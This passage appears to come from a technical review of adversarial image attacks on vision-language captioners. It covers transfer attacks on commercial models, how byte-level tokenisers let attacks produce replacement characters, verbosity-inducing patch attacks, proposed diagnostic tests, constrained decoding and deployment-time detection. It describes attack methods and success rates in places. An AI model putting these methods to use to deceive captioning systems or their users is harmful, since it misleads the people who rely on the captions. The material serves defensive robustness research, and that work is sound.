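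On that measure, M-Attack scored 0.54 on GPT-4o but only 0.26 on GPT-5.4. It scored slightly higher on Claude 4.7 (0.44) than on Claude 4.6 (0.39), so newer models are not always harder to fool. PRAF-Attack scored higher than M-Attack on every model in the table, but it also used more varied surrogates, including two that are not CLIP encoders. Some of its advantage may come from these surrogates rather than from the new method.

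Other successors match more detail in the target picture. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, argue that one summary of the whole picture is too coarse. Their earlier method, FOA-Attack, also groups the patch features into clusters and matches them with clusters in the target picture. It has to match every cluster, even when, for example, the target contains grass and the street scene being altered has nothing like it.

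The new version gives poor matches less influence. It also varies the brightness and colour balance while computing the perturbation, so the perturbation depends less on how one encoder handles colour. Jia and colleagues report that it outperforms earlier attacks on both open and commercial models.

Models that reason before they answer are also vulnerable. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) compares attacks on commercial models using 1,000 pairs of pictures. Against the "thinking" versions, FOA-Attack's success rate was 27.7% for GPT-5.4 (average similarity 0.30), 34.7% for Gemini 3 Flash (0.35) and 51.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 (0.45).

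*On Success and Simplicity* (2026) also finds that attacks transfer less well to newer OpenAI models, with the small GPT-5 models more robust than the small GPT-4.1 models. But the test measures whether a model can tell if a picture and a sentence match after an attacker has altered both, so it is weak evidence of how often captions fail.

### What the success rates leave out

The targeted rates measure how close a caption is to the target, not how far it is from the real picture, and a caption can mix the two. In one white-box example from Xu and colleagues, the model captioned a picture of a yellow train "A cat sitting in front of a train", which is partly right. A transferred attack with a similar result might pass the 0.3 threshold even though the caption still partly describes the picture. A caption that fits neither the target nor the real picture counts as a failure, although it would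 mislead a user just as badly.

A tester can avoid this problem by scoring every caption against both the original picture and the target, then comparing the score for the original picture with the chance level. Reporting separate rates for fine-tuned copies, models with the same encoder and unrelated models would also be more useful than reporting a single average.

Neither Zini and colleagues nor Sun and colleagues report replacement characters in attacked captions, but they did not count them, and their measures would not reveal them. A caption of broken characters would probably count as a success in the untargeted test by Zini and colleagues, because its meaning differs from the original, and as a failure in the targeted test by Sun and colleagues, because it does not resemble the target.

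These results don't show whether current models print � under attack. Open models are the best ones to test, since a commercial service may remove broken characters from its output before returning it.

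## How replacement characters get into a caption

A captioner's decoder produces a list of token numbers. Software then looks up what each number stands for, joins the pieces, and converts any bytes into characters. If some bytes do not form a valid character, most software prints � in their place. An altered picture can therefore put a � in the caption even when the software works correctly, by making the decoder choose tokens whose combined bytes are not valid text.

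### How UTF-8 stores characters

Computers store text as bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255. Programmers usually write each byte as two hexadecimal digits, from 00 to FF. The Unicode standard gives every character a number called a code point, and UTF-8 is the most common way to turn code points into bytes. *UTF-8 Plumbing* (Firestone, Ugare and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which 98.5% of websites used UTF-8.

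Unaccented English letters, digits and basic punctuation belong to a set of 128 characters known as ASCII, and each takes one byte. Every other character takes a lead byte and one to three continuation bytes. The value of a byte shows its role:

| Byte | Role |
|---|---|
| 00 to 7F | A complete ASCII character |
| 80 to BF | Continuation byte |
| C2 to DF | Lead byte of a two-byte character |
| E0 to EF | Lead byte of a three-byte character |
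| F0 to F4 | Lead byte of a four-byte character |
| C0, C1 and F5 to FF | Never valid |

A few lead bytes also restrict the byte after them. After E0, for example, only A0 to BF is valid.

The ellipsis (…) has the code point 2026 in hexadecimal, or 0010 0000 0010 0110 in binary. UTF-8 splits these 16 bits into 0010, 000000 and 100110, then puts 1110 in front of the first group and 10 in front of the other two. The resulting bytes are 11100010, 10000000 and 10100110, or E2 80 A6 in hexadecimal.

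The caption "a man riding a wave" contains only ASCII characters, which take one byte each, so cutting it at any point leaves valid text. A broken character can appear only if the decoder outputs at least one token with a byte above 7F, and few English captions need such a token.

### Why some tokens hold only part of a character

Byte-pair encoding builds a vocabulary from sample text. It starts with small units and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new unit, which it adds to the vocabulary. The starting units can be characters, but OpenAI's language model GPT-2 used the 256 possible bytes, so its tokeniser can represent any text.

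The merges depend on frequency and ignore the boundaries between characters. The ellipsis (E2 80 A6), the curly apostrophe (E2 80 99) and the long dash (E2 80 94) share their first two bytes. In text that contains all three, the pair E2 80 is more common than any one of the complete characters, so the algorithm may well merge it first and add the third byte later. Land and Bartolo (2024) explain in *Fishing for Magikarp* that the earlier token stays in the vocabulary after the later merge. They think this is how many vocabularies end up with tokens that hold only part of a character.

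Some tokens contain a complete character and the start of another. Firestone and colleagues show this with a Sanskrit word and one of OpenAI's later tokenisers. One token in the word consists of the bytes E0 A5 8D E0 A4. The first three bytes form a character, and the last two start another, whose third byte is in the next token.

GPT-2's vocabulary file is a text file, so it cannot directly store a token for E2 80, the first two bytes of an ellipsis. Firestone and colleagues describe the workaround, which represents every byte with a printable character. E2 becomes "â" and 80 becomes "Ģ", so a tester checking the vocabulary for this token would look for `âĢ`. A token for the whole ellipsis would appear as `âĢ¦`. Even without a token for E2 80, a caption could still contain a replacement character, because the vocabulary includes E2 and 80 as separate tokens.

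Firestone and colleagues also prove that a vocabulary with even one incomplete token can produce invalid text, because the decoder could output that token and nothing else. Conversely, if every token consists of complete characters, joining tokens always gives complete characters. A tester can therefore find out whether a captioner is capable of this failure by checking its vocabulary, without running any pictures through it. Finding out how often the failure happens requires a test.

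### What software does with invalid bytes

Software that meets invalid bytes can stop with an error, drop the bytes, or replace them. Stopping makes the problem obvious but may take down the service. SynCode, a tool that forces a language model's output to follow a grammar, crashed on all 100 prompts in an emoji test by Firestone and colleagues because it processed characters instead of bytes. Dropping the bytes hides the problem, and the Unicode standard strongly discourages it because joining the text on either side may change its meaning.

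Programmers often choose between these options with a single setting. The GPT-2 tokeniser in LiBai, a library for training large models, joins the tokens, turns the stand-ins back into bytes, and converts the bytes to text. Its `errors` parameter controls what happens to invalid bytes.

Suppose a captioner outputs a token that holds E2 80 and then the token " a", whose bytes are 20 61. With replacement switched on, the conversion runs as follows:

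1. E2 is the lead byte of a three-byte character, so two continuation bytes should follow.
2. 80 is a continuation byte, so the character is valid so far.
3. 20 is a space, so the character is incomplete.
4. The software prints one � for E2 80 and starts again at 20.
5. 20 and 61 are both complete characters, a space and an "a".

The reader sees "� a". If the next token had been A6, the result would have been an ordinary ellipsis. The token E2 80 begins several common punctuation marks, and the text becomes invalid only when the decoder follows it with a token that doesn't complete one of them.

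The Unicode standard recommends a rule for how many replacement characters to print. Starting at the first invalid position, the software takes the longest run of bytes that could begin a valid character and replaces the whole run with one �. If the byte at that position could not begin any valid character, it replaces only that byte. The table applies the rule to short examples.

| Bytes | Result | Explanation |
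|---|---|---|
| E2 80 20 61 | � a | E2 80 could begin a character |
| A6 20 61 | � a | A continuation byte has no lead byte |
| 80 A6 | �� | Neither byte could begin a character |
| F0 9F 8F 20 61 | � a | The first three bytes of the surfer emoji |
| E2 E2 80 A6 | �… | The first E2 is incomplete, and the rest is a valid ellipsis |

Python's conversion code distinguishes between failures at the first, second and third continuation byte, so it can replace the one, two or three bytes before the failure with a single �, as the rule recommends. But one common converter for single-byte tokens prints a � for each byte it cannot convert, so E2 80 becomes "��" instead of a single �.

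The number of replacement characters is therefore a poor measure of how badly a caption failed, which is another reason to count affected captions instead.

The conversion also makes it impossible to tell from the caption which bytes were there. In the table, E2 80, a lone A6 and most of an emoji all become the same �.

### What probably happened in OFA

Yin and colleagues print the character's code as `\uffd`, but this kind of code needs four hexadecimal digits. Adding a zero at the front would give U+0FFD, which Unicode has not assigned to any character. The researchers call the characters replacement characters, so they almost certainly meant `\ufffd`. They may have copied the code from a results file, since formats such as JSON often store unusual characters this way. The code doesn't explain how the character got into the caption.

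The paper does not explain the replacement characters, but they may come from OFA's tokeniser. The file that sets up the model for its tasks, Facebook's *ofa task*, loads a tokeniser named "gpt2" from fairseq, the Facebook toolkit on which OFA runs. The tokeniser reads its vocabulary from two files, `encoder.json` and `vocab.bpe`, which are both in the model's public captioning demo, OFA-Sys' *OFA-Image_Caption*. OFA's English captions therefore come from a byte-level vocabulary, which can produce incomplete characters.

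The VLAttack paper alone would not establish this. Yin and colleagues write that OFA uses byte-pair encoding, but that method can work on characters rather than bytes. They also write that BLIP uses byte-pair encoding, although BLIP's public code loads the tokeniser of the language model BERT, which uses a different method called WordPiece.

How OFA handles invalid bytes is less certain. The task file gives fairseq the tokeniser's name and the locations of the two vocabulary files, but no error setting, so fairseq's default applies. GPT-2's original code replaces invalid bytes by default, and fairseq's version derives from it, so OFA probably does the same. The published captions are consistent with this, since they contain �, which would not appear if OFA dropped invalid bytes or stopped before producing a caption.

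Byte-level decoding is therefore the likely cause, but Yin and colleagues did not demonstrate it. OFA could also have printed a � from valid bytes, because the replacement character has its own UTF-8 code, EF BF BD. If the text used to build a vocabulary contains enough of these characters, left over from conversion errors, the vocabulary can end up with a token for them. *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* (2026) warns that encoding errors and other noise in the data often produce such tokens, which then remain through training and use.

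In `encoder.json`, a token for the replacement character would appear as `ï¿½`. If OFA chose this token, it would convert to text without error, and the reader would still see �. A repair that only blocks invalid bytes would therefore not block this token.

OFA's vocabulary also has 8,192 codes for parts of pictures and 1,000 for positions in a picture, which are used for other tasks. An attack might make the decoder output one of these codes, but their names are in ASCII, so the caption would contain an odd label rather than �.

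### Causes that need no attack

A � can also come from ordinary faults in how software cuts, displays or stores text.

If the decoder reaches its maximum length before it chooses the end token, the software may cut the caption between E2 80 and A6, leaving a � as the last character. OFA's task file allows 200 tokens by default, although a test script can set a lower limit. A length limit would explain why Yin and colleagues saw incomplete sentences together with replacement characters, since such a cut produces both. But it could not produce a � in a caption of plain English words, because the decoder must be partway through a non-ASCII character when it reaches the limit.

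Streaming causes a similar problem because many services show text as the model generates it, and some convert each token to text separately. If the bytes E2 80 arrive in one token and A6 in the next, separate conversion gives "��" instead of "…". Firestone and colleagues trace this fault through several popular programs for running language models. A user reported it to Hugging Face's Text Generation Inference in 2023, and the developers of vLLM, OpenLLM and SGLang later dealt with similar faults.

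A streaming service can show false replacement characters. The usual repair is to hold back new text while it ends in �, then convert it again together with the next token. If the caption ends with an incomplete character, no further token arrives, and the program never releases the � unless it has a final step to do so. The reader then sees a clean ending, so a test that uses the streamed text can miss a real replacement character.

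Mismatched file encodings can also produce replacement characters. In Latin-1, "é" is the single byte E9. If one program saves "a café table" in Latin-1 and another reads the file as UTF-8, the second program treats E9 as the first byte of a three-byte character. The space that follows can't be part of that character, so the program replaces E9 with � and shows "a caf� table". A program that makes the opposite mistake and reads a UTF-8 ellipsis as Windows-1252 shows "â€¦", which is garbled but contains no �.

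Running clean pictures through the same software will reveal most encoding and streaming faults, provided the clean captions include some characters outside ASCII. The length problem may still not appear, because clean captions may end normally while attacked ones continue to the limit.

### A log that would settle the cause

The code for VLAttack is public, so a tester could rerun the captioning attack and record what OFA produces before any text conversion. For each caption, with both the clean and the attacked picture, the log should contain:

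1. The token numbers in order. OFA has its own dictionary, `dict.txt`, as well as GPT-2's `encoder.json`, so the log should state which numbering it uses.
2. The bytes of each token, with the boundaries between tokens.
3. Whether the decoder chose the end token or reached the length limit.
4. The result of converting all the bytes at once with the strict setting, which stops at the first invalid byte and reports its position.
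5. The caption as it appears in the final results file.

The table shows how to read the log when the final caption contains �.

| Bytes in the log | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| E2 80 20 61 | The decoder left a character incomplete and continued |
| E2 80 at the end, with the length limit reached | The limit cut a character |
| E2 80 at the end, with the end token chosen | The decoder ended the caption in the middle of a character |
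| EF BF BD | The decoder chose the replacement character itself |
| E2 80 A6, valid throughout | Streaming or a later program damaged the text |

Finding the first pattern in captions of attacked pictures would confirm the explanation for OFA. If the pattern never appeared in captions of the same pictures without the attack, the tester could also conclude that the altered pixels caused it. The tester needs the log because all five patterns can look the same in a screenshot.

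### Which captioners can produce broken characters

A captioner that uses a dictionary of whole words doesn't build characters from bytes, so it can't combine bytes wrongly. *Source code for xmodaler.functional.func_caption* (Li, 2021) looks up each number in a word list and joins the words with spaces. An attack might make such a captioner print "a a on dog", but the captioner can print � only if the word list already contains that character.

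WordPiece vocabularies, such as BERT's, split words into pieces but keep characters whole. An attack on BLIP could therefore produce a meaningless string of word pieces, but not half a character. OFA allows a closer comparison within one model family, because OFA-Sys uses a BERT dictionary for the Chinese version. If incomplete bytes cause the replacement characters, that version's captions should contain none, even when an attack makes them wrong. The Chinese and English versions also differ in their training, so this result would support the explanation but not prove it.

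Byte-fallback vocabularies combine the two approaches. Nearly all their tokens consist of complete characters, and single-byte tokens cover any other characters. Firestone and colleagues cite a rare Slavonic letter with the bytes EA 99 AE, which Google's Gemma 3 represents with three single-byte tokens. If the decoder stops after two of them, the output is invalid, as it would be with a byte-level vocabulary.

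| Captioner | Vocabulary | Can it output incomplete characters? |
|---|---|---|
| Show and Tell | Whole words | No |
| BLIP, Chinese version of OFA | WordPiece | No |
| LLaVA-1.5, built on Llama 2 | Byte fallback | Yes, through single-byte tokens |
| English OFA, ViT-GPT2, Qwen2.5-VL | Byte-level | Yes |

Byte-fallback models may break characters less often than models with byte-level vocabularies, because they need single-byte tokens only for rare characters. But Firestone and colleagues know of no experiment that compares the two directly. Llama 1 and 2 use byte fallback, while Llama 3 has a byte-level vocabulary, so upgrading a captioner's language model from Llama 2 to Llama 3 can change how the captioner fails.

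The name of a tokenisation method does not show exactly which tokens a vocabulary contains. *TokEval* (2026) reports that three of its byte-pair tokenisers lacked some of the 256 bytes because the training software had included only the bytes in its sample text. It also notes that byte fallback is off by default in Hugging Face's Tokenizers library. Land and Bartolo found that the vocabulary of the code model StarCoder2 lacked the byte F1. Such gaps limit which characters a model can read or write, but the model can still leave other characters incomplete. A tester should therefore search the vocabulary itself for incomplete tokens.

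### Incomplete tokens and under-trained tokens

Under-trained tokens are in a model's vocabulary but rarely or never occurred in its training data. A prompt that contains one can make a language model produce garbled text. The best-known example is " SolidGoldMagikarp", from GPT-2's vocabulary. A � can come from an incomplete token that is not under-trained.

If GPT-2's vocabulary represents the curly apostrophe with the token E2 80 and a second token, E2 80 would appear in every training text with that apostrophe, so it would be well trained despite being an incomplete character. The token " SolidGoldMagikarp" is poorly trained, but all its characters are complete, so it can never cause invalid bytes.

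Land and Bartolo look for under-trained tokens in three steps. They first inspect the vocabulary and check how the tokeniser encodes and decodes each token. They then use embeddings to pick out candidates, since tokens the model never saw in training tend to have similar embeddings. Finally, they give the model repetitive prompts that should make it output a candidate, and confirm the token as under-trained if its probability stays below 1%.

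Land and Bartolo confirmed 49 of 999 candidate tokens as under-trained in a medium-sized GPT-2 and 67 of 999 in the largest one. In GPT-J, another model with the same tokeniser, they confirmed 200 of 999. They think GPT-J has more because its training data were less like the text OpenAI used to build the tokeniser. OFA also reuses this tokeniser for a different purpose, so it may have many under-trained tokens too.

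Land and Bartolo left incomplete tokens out of these counts because nobody can type part of a character into a prompt. But they warn that byte-level vocabularies contain more of these fragments, which can make a model's output impossible to convert to text.

Jang and colleagues (2024) studied pairs of incomplete tokens that together form a valid but improbable combination. According to Firestone and colleagues' summary of the work, such pairs can disturb a model in much the same way as under-trained tokens. Because the text is valid, it contains no �, and a search for replacement characters would miss the problem.

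The token numbers in a log can show which bytes produced a �. A � from E2 80 could come from a common token followed by the wrong one. A � from FF would be stranger, because that byte never occurs in valid UTF-8 and the model should not have seen it in training. Land and Bartolo explain that training normally pushes the scores of unseen tokens far down. An attack would therefore have to distort the captioner's scores much more to produce FF than to produce a misplaced E2 80.

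## What the failures show about the decoder

An attack on a picture changes the features the decoder receives but not the decoder's parameters. The caption may be wrong because the decoder is working normally and describing what the misleading features represent (the faithful reading). Or the features may be so unlike those in its training that the decoder stops working properly (the breakdown reading).

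If the decoder is faithfully describing features that the attack has altered, it should write a fluent sentence about some other scene, with complete characters and a normal ending. If the decoder has broken down, it could produce bad grammar, incomplete characters, or text that never stops. The two failures need different repairs, since a better decoder would not help if the features already describe the wrong scene.

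### Fluent captions

Chen and colleagues' attack forced Show and Tell to write fluent sentences chosen in advance. The fluency of these captions therefore doesn't show how the decoder writes when an attacker hasn't chosen the sentence, so it gives little support to the faithful reading.

Lapid and Sipper provide better evidence, because their attack uses only the encoder. They open their paper with attacked copies of two paintings and show no target picture for either. ViT-GPT2 captioned the second, *Whistler's Mother*, as "Two men standing next to each other near a truck". Both captions are fluent and free of broken characters, although GPT-2's vocabulary is byte-level, so such a vocabulary allows broken characters but doesn't make them inevitable. Two captions are weak evidence of how often they occur, though. Even if 78% of attacked captions contained one, two captions picked at random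 would both be free of them about 5% of the time.

The targeted attack comes close to directly testing whether the decoder is faithful to the features it receives, since the captioner often produced the target picture's caption. But those features came from a real picture, so the decoder could be expected to handle them. An untargeted attack only pushes the features away from their original values, without keeping them in the range of real pictures.

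A decoder can also write fluent captions while making little use of the picture. Every decoder has a language prior, the probabilities it assigns to the next word based only on the words before it. *Breaking the Illusion* (2026) describes a method that finds and removes the few regions of a picture that matter most to a vision-language model. The model then relies almost entirely on its language prior and describes things that are not there. In one of the paper's examples, only 4.9% of the attention in a model's deep layers goes to the picture.

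A decoder in this state is not faithful to the features, but its captions would look the same as a faithful decoder's. Attacking several hundred different pictures would help tell the two apart. If the captions are nearly all the same few stock sentences, they probably come from the language prior. If they vary widely, and the same attacked features always give the same unusual subject, the decoder is probably reading that subject from the features.

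### Broken grammar

The ungrammatical captions that Xu and colleagues got from Show, Attend and Tell seem to support the breakdown reading. They show two examples and decline to count failures, so their work does not show that such captions are common. They argue that every meaningful caption is close to a huge number of meaningless word sequences, so an untargeted attack is likely to land on one. They conclude that captioners have not learned grammar very well.

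The attack may be partly responsible for the bad grammar. It lowers the probability of the whole clean caption, so for "a man riding a wave", making "a" unlikely helps the attacker as much as making "wave" unlikely. An attack that suppresses articles and prepositions will tend to produce bad grammar even if the decoder is otherwise sound. The block-wise attack on OFA and the encoder attack on ViT-GPT2 don't involve words, so their captions are better evidence about the decoder.

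Xu and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could force unusual sentence styles. Most training captions are active sentences, so the researchers chose a passive sentence and a sentence with a relative clause as targets. Show, Attend and Tell produced the passive sentence, but Show and Tell and a third captioner, trained with reinforcement learning, still produced active sentences. None of the three produced the relative clause.

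The decoders may have learned only a narrow range of sentence patterns. That would explain why it is hard to make them produce unfamiliar constructions, and why their output turns to nonsense when an attack pushes them outside the familiar ones. But the evidence is limited, because Xu and colleagues show only one example of each style, and their attack on Show and Tell also failed on more than half of ordinary target captions. The failures may therefore come from the attack rather than from the decoder's grammar.

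### Incomplete characters

A decoder that works normally should complete every character it starts, even when the picture's features are misleading. Such features could make an ellipsis likely, for example if they resemble those of web pictures whose captions trail off. But the first two bytes of an ellipsis, E2 80, need a third whatever the picture shows. If the broken characters that Yin and colleagues saw in OFA's captions are incomplete characters, misleading features alone don't explain them.

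The exceptions are a caption cut off at the length limit and a token for the replacement character itself. A faithful decoder might choose that token if the features resemble those of training pictures whose captions contained encoding errors. The token log described earlier would show both.

Language models sometimes leave characters incomplete without any attack. Moon, Oba and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Perplexity*, gave ten open models the first bytes of Chinese, Japanese and Korean characters and checked whether the text was valid after the models generated five more tokens. The share of fully valid outputs ranged from 0.9% for the smallest Gemma 3 model to 89.8% for a Qwen 3.5 model with 9 billion parameters. Outputs were counted as invalid even if only the last character was unfinished, so some might have become valid with another token.

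Moon and colleagues also trained their own 355-million-parameter model and tested it at 420 points during training. Its general ability to predict text levelled off after about 2.1 billion tokens, but its ability to produce valid characters took about 4.2 billion. A decoder can therefore write good sentences before it completes characters reliably. Captions in COCO are mostly plain English, so fine-tuning a decoder on them gives it few examples of multi-byte characters. This makes a breakdown in OFA plausible, but Moon and colleagues used no pictures, and they only hypothesise that an attacker could trigger invalid bytes.

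It is also unclear why OFA produced broken characters when ViT-GPT2, in the two captions above, did not. The cause could be the model or the attack, since both were different. Running both attacks on both captioners would separate these explanations.

### Captions that do not stop

Some attacks are designed to make a model's output as long as possible, which increases the energy and time needed to run it. *Inducing High Energy-Latency of Large Vision-Language Models with Verbose Images* (2024) describes an attack that makes the model less certain about each token and its output more varied. The attack increased output length 7.87 times on COCO and 8.56 times on ImageNet.

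Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ChronoPatch*, achieved long outputs without any access to the model's internal values. Their attack places patches on up to 5% of the picture, measures the length of the response, and keeps and recombines the patches that give the longest ones. A second stage makes the patches less visible. The researchers measured repetition as

rep-4 = 1 − (different runs of four words) / (all runs of four words)

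The made-up text "a dog and a dog and a dog" contains five four-word sequences, of which three are distinct, so its rep-4 is 1 − 3/5 = 40%. The table gives results for COCO pictures, with lengths in tokens.

| Model | Length limit | Average length under attack | rep-4, clean | rep-4, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-Large | 512 | 30 | 0.01% | 2.58% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 1,024 | 185 | 0.42% | 2.93% |
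| Qwen3-VL-8B | 1,024 | 938 | 0.39% | 29.54% |
| InternVL3-8B | 1,024 | 1,022 | 8.07% | 65.81% |

InternVL3 almost always reached the limit. Its clean responses averaged about 244 tokens, so the attack added nearly 780. The attacked responses had about 350 different four-item sequences, compared with about 220 in the clean ones. If those items are tokens, most of the added text was repetition.

BLIP's captions became longer but stayed far below the limit. Xing and colleagues report an increase of 47.92%, but the other lengths in their results imply an average of about 22.7 tokens on clean images and an increase of about 32%. BLIP normally writes short captions, which may make it more likely to end a sentence even when the features are wrong, so results for models that write long descriptions may not apply to short captions.

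Random noise and JPEG compression shortened the responses or barely changed their length, so simple damage to the picture doesn't explain the long responses. But finding long responses often didn't require the full search. Trying random patches on Qwen3-VL and keeping the best produced responses that reached the length limit on 63.3% of pictures, compared with 95.8% for the full search.

Endless repetition fits the breakdown reading better, because a decoder describing the wrong scene should still finish its description. But the features may only need to start the loop. Once the decoder has repeated a phrase several times, that text is part of its input and makes another repetition more likely, perhaps even with clean features.

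The way the software chooses tokens also contributes to these failures. Xing and colleagues used greedy search, then tested a repetition penalty, which lowers the scores of tokens the model has already used. The penalty shortened attacked responses by 45% for Qwen3-VL and 66% for InternVL3. But it also changed 94 of 100 clean responses for Qwen3-VL and 51 of 100 for InternVL3.

### Following one word through the decoder

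A caption shows only which token the decoder chose at each step. Arokiaraj, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Corrupted but Correct*, tried to see how an attack affects the decoder before that choice. They altered 200 COCO pictures to make Qwen2.5-VL-7B write "A coconut." and tracked the rank of "coconut" among the model's 152,064 tokens at each layer. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the features of an earlier layer.

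The attack had two stages, the first on the encoder alone and the second on the whole model. The table shows how the average rank of "coconut" changed compared with the clean picture. A negative number means the word moved closer to first place.

| Result of the attack | Pictures measured | Change on entering the decoder | Change at the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder stage succeeded, "coconut" in the output | 38 | −5,724 | −3,754 |
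| Encoder stage succeeded, no "coconut" | 9 | −2,274 | −3,232 |
| Encoder stage failed | 50 of 153 | −3,619 | +1,580 |

Arokiaraj and colleagues conclude that the attack affects the encoder about equally in all pictures, and that the decoder then strengthens the false signal in some and suppresses it in others. If so, a third reading is possible, in which the decoder receives misleading features but suppresses them.

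Their results support this only weakly. They sorted the pictures by how well the attack on the encoder had worked, so the groups already differed before the decoder ran. In the pictures with "coconut" in the output, the change was also smaller at the decoder's last layer than on entry, so the decoder did not strengthen it. The suppression in the last group is more interesting, but the researchers did not alter the decoder's internal values to check whether the suppression caused the outcome.

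Another result suggests a measurement error. After the word "A", "coconut" ranked exactly 3,488th as the next word for all 200 pictures, both clean and attacked. Arokiaraj and colleagues call this a constant of the model's architecture. But if the picture had any influence on that prediction, the rank should vary at least slightly, so the calculation may have left the picture out.

The figure also conflicts with the paper's claim that the attack brought the loss for the target caption close to zero. A token in 3,488th place has a probability of at most 1/3,488, so its loss is at least 8.2. Even if the other two tokens in the caption had zero loss, the average would be at least 2.7. The experiment needs repeating before anyone relies on it, but tracking a token's rank through the layers would also be a good way to study broken characters.

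### Tests that would separate the readings

The most direct test is to swap the image features while the decoder is writing. Suppose an attacked caption contains the incomplete character E2 80 followed by " a". The tester gives the decoder the same tokens up to and including E2 80, once with the attacked features and once with the clean ones, and compares the next token. If the decoder completes the character only with the clean features, the attacked features cause the break at that step. If it fails with both, the text already written is enough to cause the break. The same method would show whether clean features can end a repeating loop.

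The swap has to be complete. In *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a model given a corrupted picture could still recover the correct answer when researchers replaced its internal values for the text tokens with values from a clean run, so the text tokens must have carried information about the picture. In OFA, the encoder processes the instruction together with the picture, so the tester should replace the encoder's output for both and recompute the decoder's stored values for the caption so far.

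It also helps to know what the attacked features represent. *Unveiling the Lack of LVLM Robustness to Fundamental Visual Variations* (2025) describes a way to find the tokens closest to a picture feature h, by taking the largest values of

softmax(hEᵀ)

where E contains the embeddings of all the tokens in the vocabulary. If the closest tokens for an attacked surfing photograph include "truck" and the caption mentions a truck, the decoder is probably being faithful. The method suits models such as LLaVA, which feed picture features to the language model alongside word embeddings. For other captioners, the tester can check how far the attacked features are from those of the nearest real picture.

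Entropy measures the decoder's uncertainty about the next token:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

The entropy is about 0.47 bits if one token has a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, and about 10 bits if 1,000 tokens are equally likely. The tester should also record the rank of the token that broke the character, with both clean and attacked features. Moving from second to first would be a small disturbance, while moving from 20,000th to first would be a serious breakdown.

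The search method matters because sampling, which picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, will sometimes pick a very unlikely one. If invalid tokens have a combined probability of 0.5% at each step, a 12-token caption will contain at least one about 6% of the time, although greedy search might never choose one. The tester should therefore run greedy search, beam search and sampling on the same features. Moon and colleagues suggest that beam search or sampling might recover some characters that greedy search gets wrong, but they leave the comparison to future work.

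The comparison with random noise needs two controls. The first adds noise to the image that changes the pixel values as much as the attack does, but this usually changes the features much less. The second should therefore add a random change directly to the features, as large as the change the attack caused. If the second control also produces broken text, the decoder fails on unfamiliar features in general, and the attacker's particular pattern matters less.

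| Test | Faithful decoder | Decoder breakdown |
|---|---|---|
| Swap features after E2 80 | Completes the character with either set | Completes it only with clean features, or not at all |
| Closest tokens to the features | Match the subject of the false caption | Have little to do with the caption |
| Entropy | Similar to clean captions | Much higher, or very low in a loop |
| Change the search method | Few or no � with greedy or beam search | � even with greedy search |
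| Large random change to the features | May also break the text | Breaks the text about as often as the attack |

OFA's scores under attack suggest that many captions still contained ordinary phrases. For most pictures, then, the decoder may have been faithful to its input or relied on its language prior, and it may have broken down on a few.

### Forbidding invalid bytes

Software can prevent incomplete characters by restricting which tokens the decoder may choose, a method called constrained decoding. It can track the rules of UTF-8 with a small set of states, such as "between characters" or "one more byte needed". At every step, the software checks each token's bytes against the current state, sets the probability of any token that would break the rules to zero, and rescales the other probabilities.

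Suppose, with invented numbers, that the decoder has just produced the bytes E2 80. It assigns a probability of 0.60 to " a", which is invalid here, and 0.36 to other invalid tokens. The byte 99, which would complete a curly apostrophe, gets 0.03, and A6, which would complete an ellipsis, gets 0.01. After the software removes the invalid tokens, the apostrophe has a probability of 75% and the ellipsis 25%. Greedy search picks the apostrophe, and the caption continues.

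The software must also forbid the end token in the middle of a character, and it must not start a character that the length limit would cut off. It has to check bytes rather than whole characters. Firestone and colleagues give the example of the symbol ∀, which a tokeniser may split into one token for the bytes E2 88 and another for the byte 80. Neither token is a valid character by itself, so a filter that accepts only whole characters would make the symbol impossible to write.

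Constrained decoding guarantees valid text but not correct text. After Firestone and colleagues changed SynCode to work with bytes, it stopped crashing but chose the right emoji for only 62 of their 100 prompts. Moon and colleagues examined 51 cases in which their model gave the correct character a higher probability overall but greedy search chose a wrong byte. The wrong byte was a valid continuation in all 51 cases, so constrained decoding would not have changed any of them.

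In an attacked caption, the constraint replaces � with a valid character, such as the apostrophe above, but it can't recover what the picture showed. It also removes a sign that something went wrong. In the example, the decoder gave 96% of its probability to invalid tokens, but a reader would see only an odd apostrophe.

The software can keep this information by recording each step at which the constraint changed the choice, along with the total probability of the tokens it removed. Moon and colleagues suggest using the rate of these changes to monitor training. A tester could compare the rate for clean and attacked pictures to see how often the decoder would have broken a character without the constraint, even though no � appears in the caption.

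## Detecting the failure in use

The operator of a captioning service has only the uploaded picture and its caption, and can't compare the picture with the original as a tester can. Fast checks can cover every upload but miss fluent false captions, and the checks that look for those can take many seconds per picture. The operator should therefore run the fastest checks first and keep the slow ones for pictures that already look suspicious.

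### Checking the text

The fastest check is to search the caption for � and invalid bytes. It should run on the decoder's raw output, before any cleaning, and takes almost no time compared with generating a caption. If the service uses constrained decoding, invalid bytes cannot occur, so the operator should instead monitor how often the constraint changes a token.

This search misses valid characters that don't belong in the text. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), by the AI company Anthropic, describes a case caused by a serving fault rather than an attack. On 25 August 2025, Anthropic deployed a faulty configuration to some of the servers that run its Claude models. A performance optimisation then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should rarely appear in the context. Some people who wrote in English saw Thai or Chinese characters in the reply, such as the Thai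 greeting "สวัสดี", and some code contained obvious syntax errors.

A search for � would have missed the Thai characters because they were complete and valid, but a check for unexpected characters would have caught them. The operator of an English captioner can list the characters that occur in clean captions and flag any caption that contains others, though this will also flag a correct caption that quotes a Chinese shop sign.

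The fault affected two models until 28 August and a third until 2 September, when Anthropic reversed the change. The company's usual evaluations had not shown the problem, partly because the models often recover from isolated mistakes. Two other faults in the same weeks caused different symptoms on different platforms, which made the user reports look random. Anthropic has since added tests for unexpected characters to its deployment process. The first fault did not affect other companies' platforms that offer the same models, so sending the same request to one of them would have helped locate it. An operator who suspects an attack can also send a flagged picture to a different platform and compare the captions.

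The next check uses the probabilities the decoder assigned to its tokens. Its usual form is the average log probability:

(1/n) × Σₜ log p(Sₜ | I, S₁, …, Sₜ₋₁)

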